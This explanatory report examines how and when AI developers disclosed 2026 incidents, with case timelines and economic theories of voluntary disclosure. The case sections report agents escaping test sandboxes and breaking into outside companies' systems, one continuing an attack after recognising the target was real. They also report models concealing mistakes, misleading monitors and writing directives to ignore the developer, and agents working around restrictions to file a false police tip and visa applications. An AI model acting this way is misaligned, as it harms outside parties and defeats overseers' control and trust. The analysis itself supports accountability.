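# Why AI developers conceal or publicize incidents and alarming internal findings

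## Who learns of an AI failure, and what a developer can do with the knowledge

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems are usually the first to know when those systems fail, show dangerous abilities or act against instructions. They then largely decide whether to publish what they found, privately warn a regulator or an injured party, or keep quiet. Telling anyone outside the company, publicly or in confidence, counts as disclosure.

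The choice to conceal or publicize a failure matters most at the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many of their models now run as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own by writing programs, searching the web and logging in to other services. A failing agent can therefore harm people who have never used the product.

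United States federal law has no broad requirement that developers publish dangerous behavior or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm, according to a September 2026 legal explainer from CNA. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) notes that California and the European Union do require some reports to authorities, but only for the most serious cases. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

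### What a developer sees

The developer's advantage begins in training, when a model learns from enormous numbers of examples and tasks. Training and testing produce logs of what the model did and, often, of the intermediate reasoning it wrote before answering. Outsiders can see those logs only if the company shares them. The company also watches its own staff use new models before or without public release, a practice called internal deployment. These models can be much more capable than anything on sale. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says that more than two dozen sources told Axios that some unreleased models at the two companies had hidden how they reached their answers or given human monitors misleading explanations. Those accounts are anonymous and second-hand, and outsiders have no ready way to check them.

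After release, developers learn of failures from complaints, support tickets and automated filters that screen conversations. They have complete documentation of their systems and know which tools each system can access, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). When they keep their incident reports internal, nobody else can analyze the causes, hold the company to account or build public awareness of the risk.

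Developers still miss many failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) notes that signs of trouble are scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of apps built on a model. It cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some harms are so diffuse that only the people harmed can report them.

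Outsiders sometimes reveal an AI failure. In September 2026, independent researchers described about 17,000 posts that they had reconstructed from the edit history of a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could reconstruct the posts because the agents had left traces on somebody else's website, which would not happen with a failure confined to the developer's own machines.

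Outsiders may find evidence of an incident and still be unable to tell whose AI was responsible. Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, reported in late September 2026 that agents had made crude and apparently failed attempts to hack a Canadian government archive in May and June. It could not confidently link them to OpenAI, though the pattern resembled activity it had attributed to the company's agents, according to the Associated Press in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

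### Incidents, near misses and alarming findings

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operator authorized. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. An incident can also occur when a model follows its user's instructions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes among its examples a $25.6 million scam that criminals carried out with the help of AI.

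A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a killing. The Associated Press reported that the tip went to spam and never reached the police. This can be called a near miss because filling in forms was arguably part of the task and no detective followed a false lead. A company with a stricter view of what it had authorized could fairly call it an incident.

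An alarming finding is a research or test result that suggests serious risk, though nothing has yet gone wrong outside the test. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that, while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal their mistakes and invented missing historical data. No customer received the false data, but the same behavior would be hard to spot in a released model doing someone's accounts.

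Official bodies and researchers define AI incidents differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, limits "AI incident" to actual harm and calls potential dangers "AI hazards" in its *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. Under that definition, the Philadelphia tip would probably not be an incident. The AI Incident Database also accepts alleged "near harm" events. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes how aviation investigators examine near misses under international rules, without assigning blame. AI has no widely adopted equivalent, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

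Developers also have no settled way to count incidents. One finding OpenAI published in September 2026 was that an unreleased model had written instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries and treated them as one case, but another company might have logged 27 cases or none.

### From event to disclosure

Between an event and the outside world lie several decisions, usually by different people.

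OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press as ways the company may learn of a safety incident. OpenAI thus acknowledges that a developer may first learn of its own failure from a regulator or a news report.

Someone then classifies the event. Staff at OpenAI assess whether it qualifies as an AI safety incident, grade its severity and notify the relevant teams. Many companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, partly because a written record of harm may end up as evidence in a lawsuit. The label matters because an engineer who receives a bug report will fix the bug but has no particular reason to ask who outside the company should hear about it.

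After someone notices a failure, the people with the authority to act on it may still not hear about it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one internal team saw agents passing messages to each other and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message channel or grasp its significance, and the tests resumed.

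Under a procedure that OpenAI announced on September 16, 2026, any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what people intended. Safety and alignment teams then assign the case to one of three tracks. Cases ready for disclosure go public within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which typically involve third parties, take longer. An employee whom the reviewers overrule can appeal to senior leadership, Fried and Sabin reported. The procedure is voluntary, and OpenAI itself decides how to handle each case.

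Last, the company tells someone. In the July case, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20, then notified Hugging Face and made its role public on July 21. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

### Ignorance, delay, selection and concealment

From outside, every failure to disclose looks like silence. The causes differ, and so does the blame.

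Ignorance means that the people who could have disclosed a failure did not know about it. Perhaps nobody noticed, or one team noticed and the decision-makers never heard, as OpenAI says happened in the early summer of 2026. That explanation comes from the company and is the least damaging one available to it. Ignorance also does not excuse everything, since a company can choose how much to know. If its lawyers discourage written accounts of harm, its executives are partly responsible for what they later don't know.

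A company that delays knows about the failure and intends to disclose it later. Some companies delay because they are honestly checking what happened. But *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the testing firm Irregular told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in late July 2026 that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. The companies disclosed separately over the following weeks, with Google last. Since Irregular notified all four in the same period, the gaps between disclosures probably had more to do with how each company handled the news than with when it heard.

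Selection means disclosing only part of what happened, or disclosing it to only some people. OpenAI admitted in September that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited to group several cases into one report, or had put them in system cards, the documents developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and known risks. The company also cautioned that its six new reports did not show how often such behavior occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the six cases are nearly all there were or a small sample.

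Concealment is deliberate when someone in authority knows of the problem, understands that outsiders have a claim to the information or would act on it, and tries to keep it from them. Telling a regulator but not the press doesn't meet that definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that under European rules, incident reports go to officials and not to the public. Proving concealment depends on dated records of who knew what, which the company holds. The distinction also matters legally. According to CNA, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products by hiding known dangers.

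It is hard to tell from dates alone whether a developer was unaware of a failure or slow to disclose it. According to Fried and Sabin, the earliest of OpenAI's six cases took place in October 2025, about eleven months before publication. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behavior the company had observed in the previous six months. Both accounts can be true if nobody noticed the October event until the spring, in which case OpenAI was unaware of it for much of the gap. If somebody noticed it sooner, OpenAI delayed disclosing it.

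### Who can use the news

Those affected by an AI failure have the most urgent need to know about it. A firm whose servers an AI agent has broken into can fix the vulnerability, replace stolen passwords, warn its customers and perhaps sue. It needs exact technical details within hours.

Regulators can order repairs or impose penalties where the law allows. A government that pools reports from developers and users also learns things that no single firm knows and can coordinate fixes, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). But the reporting system described there covers only events after a model's release, so it would not catch the July break-in or several of OpenAI's six cases, which arose in training or testing.

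A rival that learns of a failure can check its own models for the same fault, which is useful when companies share methods and suppliers. It can also use the news against the discloser in a sales pitch. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts by the research group GovAI, 96% agreed that leading laboratories should report accidents and near misses to state bodies and to one another. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, who included that result in an overview of incident reporting, knew of no major laboratory with a policy for such reporting.

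Investors want to know whether a failure will cost money. Publicly traded US companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, meaning important to investors. A company about to sell shares must also describe its risks to buyers. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had paused training of a new model for more than a month to strengthen its security, and that such pauses could delay revenue, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

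The public is the broadest audience. It includes journalists, voters, users who may switch products, and independent researchers who may test a company's account of a failure. Most of them need to know how serious the failure was, how often it happens and whether the company has fixed it, but have little use for the exact details of the flaw.

### Why outsiders want disclosure, and when it does harm

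The simplest reason to disclose an AI failure is that admitting a fault in public puts a company under pressure to fix it. McGregor stresses learning most, because without a shared record each product team repeats the mistakes of others, whereas aviation became safe by studying its failures. Outsiders also want to know whom to hold responsible, and lawmakers need evidence about risks so that they don't have to rely on companies' descriptions.

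These purposes conflict. People describe their errors most frankly when nobody will punish them for it. Shrishak (2023), quoted by Stein-Perlman and colleagues, proposes making near-miss reporting voluntary and confidential and giving those who report limited immunity from fines. Engineers would probably learn more under such a scheme, but the public would not learn which company had the near miss.

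Publicity can also do damage. If an agent discovers a flaw in widely used software, announcing it before the software's maker has a fix could help criminals exploit it. Security researchers therefore tell the maker first and publish afterwards, a practice called coordinated disclosure. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* allows publishing a flaw in someone else's product if, for example, the maker gives permission, there is credible evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or the maker cannot be reached or fails to act. Similar caution applies to a report that would teach readers how to misuse a model or build a more dangerous one.

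This argument justifies delaying disclosure to the public, but not to the software's maker or the victim, who can limit the damage. It also fits security flaws better than safety failures. Security reporting aims to protect a system from attackers, and a patch usually leaves that system less vulnerable, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains. Safety reporting aims to protect people from the system, and a failure such as a model's tendency to hide its mistakes may have no patch. A developer that waits for a complete fix before publishing such a finding could wait for years, while other developers go on training models without the warning.

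## What developers disclosed in 2026, when, and who prompted it

Companies, victims and journalists have released enough dates to reconstruct roughly how the main AI incidents of 2026 became public. Most began when agents in a test reached real systems on the internet, either through a connection left open or by exploiting a flaw in the software meant to contain them. The table covers disclosures from July to October. It uses "knew" for the point when a company's staff recognized that their own model had caused the event, even if they had seen warning signs earlier.

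| Case | Event | Company knew | Affected party told | Public told | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | July 7–13 | July 20 | July 20–21 | July 21 | Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16 |
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September | By September 23 | OpenAI's own investigation |
| Anthropic's Claude, three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | OpenAI's Hugging Face disclosure |
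| Anthropic's Claude, fourth break-in | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 | Gathering records for an outside evaluator |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Late July at the latest | Unclear | September 18 | *Wall Street Journal* report |
| Meta model | Before late July | Late July at the latest | Unclear | August | Probably a notice from the testing firm |
| Anthropic's Claude, 20 visa applications | May 2026 (one); August 2025 or 2026 (19) | Unclear | October 8 | By October 10 | Anthropic's widened review |
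| Anthropic's Claude, false Philadelphia police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | Anthropic's widened review |

### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

Hugging Face's July 16 announcement did not name a culprit, according to SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructed the sequence of events from OpenAI's talk at a security conference in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials, the digital keys to an account. Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were the intruders.

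The two companies issued a joint statement on July 21. OpenAI said it had told its models to attempt complex attacks as a test, and that they targeted Hugging Face because the platform stored the test's solutions. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told SAN that the statement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Johannes Klingebiel of Media Lab Bayern objected to describing a model as "going rogue" because he thought it shifted the blame from the people who ran the experiment to the software.

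July 20 is the latest reasonable date to give for when OpenAI knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. One sign was the message channel that one of its teams saw in May. Another was an outage that agents caused in early July, which OpenAI acknowledged in its August 26 technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its outside investigators to examine only July 7 to 13, so the account of the earlier weeks is OpenAI's own. If OpenAI had treated the May discovery as reportable, Hugging Face might have heard about the danger about six weeks before the attack.

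In June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, reports that OpenAI then waited a month to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

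The apology matters because OpenAI concedes that it had something to share. A company has some reason to delay a public account until it has confirmed the facts, since early accounts are often wrong. That is a much weaker reason to delay telling the portal's owner, who could have started checking its records while OpenAI finished checking its own.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing records of its hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's statement, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published on July 30. In the most serious incident, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another,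 15 real systems ran a malicious software package that Claude had published.

Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach by July 27 had noticed a break-in. The earliest break-in dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence in its files for about three months without looking at it.

Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that ran the tests. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but it did. The company therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that it had set up the test badly and Claude had largely done what the test asked. It also admitted that both companies could have monitored the tests in real time and reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

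The explanation fits some of the evidence better than the rest. In all four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the target was real but continued the attack. The newest of the three models stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, though only after breaking in. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

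Several observers questioned the timing. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, found it strange that Anthropic was only now sharing a three-month-old incident. Jake Moore of the security company ESET suggested that the publicity around OpenAI's case had made it easier for Anthropic to admit its own. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search.

Both explanations could be true, since a rival's disclosure can give a company a reason to look and make it less embarrassing to report what it finds. The dates are some evidence against the idea that Anthropic had been saving the story for a good moment, but they come from Anthropic, which has not given outsiders everything they would need to check them. Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained in a September 2 letter that Anthropic had refused a request for its logs.

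In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a set that its first review had missed. The set included a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published the case on September 9. By then it had widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, using automated filters to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four break-ins.

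### Google and Meta

Google confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. Irregular, the cybersecurity firm that ran the tests, told Axios that the same security problem had led to the incidents at the other developers (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected companies. Google also notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

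Google did not say in its statement when it learned of the break-ins. The best evidence is Irregular's late-July notice to the developers. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review. If that is right, Irregular could hardly have warned Google before July 23. Google could still have found the break-ins earlier in its own records, which nobody outside the company can check. It therefore stayed publicly silent for at least seven weeks, which fits Fischer and Presta's estimate of nearly two months.

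Google said it had no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini stopped in each case after recognizing that it had reached a real company, but it had already used guessed or exposed passwords to get in. Anthropic's newest model also stopped itself after a break-in. By contrast, Anthropic published that incident, along with two worse ones.

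Meta disclosed its own case in August. It said that its model had neither escaped a secure testing space nor carried out an advanced cyberattack, ETV Bharat reported. This indicates how difficult the break-in was, but not what harm it caused. Anthropic said its models also got in through an open connection and used basic techniques, but one of them reached a real company's data.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

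By autumn, Anthropic had extended its search to tests where it had deliberately given Claude internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes less serious cases from this search. In one, Claude ran commands on a university's server after an analysis tool on the university's website returned an error. In another, an unreleased model couldn't open a practice version of a government form, so it found the real one and submitted that. According to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), Anthropic attributed most of the behavior to "persistence", a tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping.

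Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some details came from the affected agencies instead. A US State Department official confirmed that Claude had submitted 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). Anthropic had told the department on October 8. It isn't clear whether the practice-form case in Anthropic's report was one of these applications.

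Press accounts differ on when Claude submitted 19 of the applications. PJ Media, a conservative outlet, puts them in August 2025. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report that draws on *The Washington Post*, puts them in August 2026. If the earlier date is right, the applications went unreported for about 14 months. If the later date is right, the delay was five to ten weeks, but Claude was filing forms on a government website after Anthropic had begun its review and publicly promised closer monitoring.

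The Philadelphia case has firmer dates. Claude sent its invented tip on July 18. Police said Anthropic told them it had discovered the tip on September 28, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic notified the department on October 7. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが"軽微な違反"をやりたい放題* puts the notice on October 8, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. October 7, the police date, is probably right, since the department received the notice. Company representatives met police officials on October 8, which may explain the discrepancy.

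Police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it. The company said it had told Claude never to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. It described the impact of all these cases as minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company has nevertheless cut live web access for its internal tests.

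### OpenAI's deadlines for reporting misalignment

The procedure OpenAI announced on September 16 sets publishing deadlines of six and 12 business days. By comparison, counting from the day each company knew, Anthropic took four business days to publicly disclose its first three break-ins and nine to disclose the police tip, while Google took at least 34.

This standard is stricter than the policy, because every case in the table involves a third party and OpenAI could probably have put most of them on its slower track for complex cases. The firm deadlines mainly cover misbehavior that stays inside the company. They are still useful, because outsiders have almost no other way to learn about such cases, but they would have done little to help the Australian government.

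### How long disclosure took, and what set it off

When a company or news report gives only a month, the ranges below run from the earliest possible date to the latest. The visa applications are not included because it is unclear when Anthropic discovered them.

| Case | From event to company knowing | From knowing to telling the affected party | From knowing to telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
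| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 7–13 days | 0–1 day | 1 day |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 1–3 months | About a month | About a month or longer |
| Anthropic, first three break-ins | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | 6–8 months | Up to 39 days | 9–39 days |
| Google | Up to 3 months | Unclear | At least 7 weeks |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Within 6 weeks of Irregular's notice |
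| Anthropic, police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 11 days |

In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before the company knew about the incidents. Anthropic could not report what it had not noticed, but it is partly to blame for not noticing sooner, because it had the records all along and found the first three break-ins within two days of looking for them.

OpenAI's two cases differ most in how quickly it disclosed them after discovery. It acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day, when the victim had already announced a break-in and was presumably looking for the culprit. It took a month to tell the Australian government, which was still relying on OpenAI for the news. This fits the suspicion that a company moves faster when the story is already out, but two cases can't establish a rule, and the Medicare investigation may have been harder.

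The disclosures also came close together. OpenAI's statement in July led to Anthropic's nine days later, then Meta's in August and Google's in September. The timing was partly innocent, because all four companies had incidents in Irregular's tests and one discovery there exposed the others. Anthropic made its later reports after widening its own search, so its October cases do not show that Claude was behaving worse by then.

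People outside the company prompted most of the disclosures. Hugging Face had already announced its break-in, a newspaper reported Google's, independent researchers exposed the German wiki posts, and Anthropic found its fourth break-in while preparing records for METR. In one exception, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic itself reported that the filters were off and raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". But an outside tip in April revealed a second failure on the same platforms.

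These patterns come only from cases that became public. Two of Anthropic's first three victims had noticed nothing, and the Philadelphia tip was in a spam folder, so those cases would probably not be in the table if Anthropic had kept quiet. If other companies found similar incidents and did not disclose them, the true delays are longer than these figures suggest. Anthropic's many entries may also reflect how hard it searched, while a developer with no entries may have had no incidents or never looked. According to Casar's September letter, Anthropic did not answer his question about how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorized environment.

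## The economics of voluntary disclosure

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how to interpret a company's silence, mostly with sellers and corporate managers in mind. Their best-known result is that a company can't hide bad news for long, even if no law forces it to speak. The assumptions behind this result fit AI developers poorly, which helps explain why silence about AI incidents is so hard to interpret.

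### Why silence should give a company away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers know from a box's size that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or make a vague but true statement, such as "at least three". Lying is pointless because anyone can open the box afterwards and count.

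Suppose a seller says a box holds at least six apples. If it held seven, the seller could have said "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even one apple would have mentioned it. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best by stating the exact number.

Grossman chose a hard case for voluntary disclosure, a monopolist who will never deal with the same buyers again. Competition strengthens the argument because it gives good sellers rivals to distinguish themselves from.

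In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides, Smith uses students' grades to illustrate the process economists call unraveling. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. Observers then expect a silent student to have about 2.9, halfway between 2.0 and 3.8, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing their average. Once they do, the expected average of a silent student falls to 2.45, and another group has a reason to reveal theirs. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain.

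*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may withhold them but not misreport them. Buyers assume that whatever he leaves out is unfavorable, so he does best to tell them everything. Milgrom states that this result requires buyers to be able to check each fact, and also the claim "I have reported everything I know."

If all this held for AI, a developer that had found one break-in would announce it, for fear that outsiders would otherwise assume there had been ten. Governments could ban lying and would not need to require disclosure.

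### When outsiders can't tell whether the company knows

In 1985, the accounting scholar Ronald Dye proposed one reason this conclusion might not hold. In his theory, as set out in Smith's slides, managers may or may not have received news, and those without news cannot prove it. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) addresses the same problem. When a firm is silent, investors can't tell whether its managers know nothing or know something bad, and that doubt lets some firms withhold bad news.

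A worked example shows how much firms can hide. Suppose a firm's quality is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. For an AI developer, this could be the grade an outsider would give its safety record after seeing everything the company had found. The firm knows its own quality with probability p. Outsiders know p but not whether a given firm knows its quality, so they assume a silent firm has the average quality of all firms that would stay silent.

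An informed firm discloses if its quality is higher than the grade for silence and hides it otherwise. Call the dividing line the cutoff, t. Among silent firms, the ignorant ones make up a share 1 − p of all firms and have an average quality of ½. The ones hiding something make up a share p × t, and their average quality is t/2. A firm exactly at the cutoff gets the same grade either way, so t must equal the average across both groups:

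t = [(1 − p) × ½ + (p × t) × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

Multiplying this out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is t = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p.

To check the formula, take 1,000 firms and set p at 0.9. About 100 firms don't know their quality, which averages 0.5. Of the 900 that do, 24% (216 firms) hide it, and their quality averages 0.12. The average across all 316 silent firms is 0.24, which equals the cutoff.

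| Chance that the firm knows its quality | Cutoff below which it hides | Firms that stay silent | Silent firms that are hiding something | All firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 21% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Even if outsiders are 90% sure that a company has a finding, the company can hide nearly the worst quarter of possible findings. If they are 99% sure, it can still hide the worst 9%. This matters more for AI than for apples, because the worst findings are the ones outsiders most need to know about.

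The share of firms that hide something, shown in the last column, rises before it falls. If firms go from a 50% to a 75% chance of knowing their own quality, more of them hide something because more of them have discovered something bad. Outsiders still gain, since the share of firms that disclose rises from 29% to 50%. But a rule that made developers look somewhat harder for problems could increase the number of cover-ups for a while.

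The cutoff also depends on what outsiders believe the company has done, even if they are wrong. A developer that has searched all its logs can still hide any finding below 0.41 if outsiders think there is only an even chance that it looked.

A good reputation doesn't solve this problem. Smith shows that when outsiders initially expect higher quality from a firm, its cutoff for disclosure is at least as high, because they judge its silence more generously. If quality follows a bell curve, the average doesn't affect the chance that the firm discloses. A well-regarded developer could then disclose as often as a poorly regarded one while hiding findings that the other would publish. The number of disclosures is a better indicator of how likely a company is to know of its problems than of how bad they are.

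### When disclosure is expensive

A firm may also stay silent when everybody knows it is informed. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 theory, disclosure has a fixed cost, c, such as the work of checking and preparing the information or the advantage it gives competitors.

If p is 1 and quality is on the same scale from 0 to 1, the silent firms are those below the cutoff t, and their average quality is t/2. A firm at the cutoff gets t − c if it discloses and t/2 if it doesn't. Setting these equal gives t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, firms below 0.2 stay silent, and with a cost of 0.5 or more, no firm discloses. When both obstacles are present, the cutoff is higher than with either one alone. For example, if the chance of knowing is 90% and the cost is 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.35.

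Richarson (2001) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure* that Verrecchia (1990) found that the cutoff above which a firm discloses its information falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts the firm more. A developer would therefore find it easier to keep quiet about a vague safety test result than about a clear one.

According to Smith, critics often ask why the cost of disclosure should be the same for every firm. It clearly differs among AI developers, because lawsuits and official investigations mostly threaten companies that have bad news to report, while a company with a clean record can publish it at little cost. If only firms with a quality below 0.3 face any cost, all the others disclose, and outsiders estimate a silent firm's quality at no more than 0.15. Fear of lawsuits can explain why a developer hides a break-in, but not why outsiders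 would still think well of that developer. They would do so only if some developers with good records also had a reason to stay quiet. Those developers may not want to show rivals how they contain their agents, or nobody may have asked them.

### How people read silence

Unraveling requires an audience that is suspicious when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people are suspicious enough, using a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another player, who then acted. The researchers also collected the players' beliefs about each other.

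In a disclosure game, senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. So full unraveling failed even in this simple game, and senders seem to have anticipated the receivers' lack of skepticism.

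The condition about feedback matters for AI because outsiders rarely find out what a developer kept quiet about. They may have to wait for a leak or a newspaper report, as they did with Google's three break-ins. A game is still a weak guide to how professional investors or regulators behave, since these professionals have more at stake and more time to think.

A company can gain by hiding low quality even if only some of its audience is credulous. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from zero to one, and that a company knows its own quality and can disclose it for free. Half its audience treats silence as a sign of average quality, and the other half reasons like Grossman's buyers. If the company cares about the average opinion, it will hide any quality below one-third. If only a fifth of the audience is credulous, it will hide any quality below one-sixth. A commentary on VoxEU, an economics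 site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

Research on real companies gives the theories mixed support. Smith lists studies of firms that redact details from contracts they must file with US regulators, and of managers who refuse to answer questions about amounts, places and dates on calls with investors. These cases fit Verrecchia's theory, since the managers plainly had the information. But Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma found in 2020 that theories of voluntary disclosure couldn't explain how often managers publish bad-news forecasts.

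Smith suggests that these theories are wrong to assume that managers care only about the short-term share price. Managers may also want a reputation for candor, or fear a lawsuit if they disclose late. Anthropic may have had motives like these when it published its July 2026 report. The victims it had reached were unaware of the break-ins, so it could probably have kept quiet at little immediate risk. A wish to seem candid would explain why it published, but so would unraveling, because OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier had given outsiders a reason to suspect that other developers had similar cases.

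### Do the assumptions hold for AI developers?

Outsiders often can't tell whether an AI company has looked for problems. Smith contrasts corporate earnings, which managers must know something about, with drug trials, whose results arrive at times investors can't predict. A developer's routine pre-release tests are more like earnings. If a company had reported the same test for several models in a row and left it out for the next, readers would be right to suspect a bad result. Break-ins and other incidents are more like drug trials, because outsiders don't know when, or whether, there is anything to report.

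A company may also wait to release a drug trial result because of what it might learn next. *Not Only What But Also When* makes this point by extending the theories of Dye and of Jung and Kwon to two periods. An AI developer halfway through a review of its logs likewise has to choose between disclosing what it has found and waiting until it knows more.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a company knows something. One OpenAI team noticed a message channel weeks before the company says its leaders understood it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* discusses Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general whose motives were still unclear a decade or so later. Listeners must judge both the facts and how much of them a witness knows, and unraveling stops when they can't. Outsiders reading OpenAI's account are in the same position.

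A company can reduce doubt about whether it looked for incidents by describing its search. Anthropic published how many test runs and transcripts it had reviewed, so it can no longer plausibly claim that it never looked at those records. But the size of a search doesn't prove that it was good, and Anthropic's first review missed a break-in.

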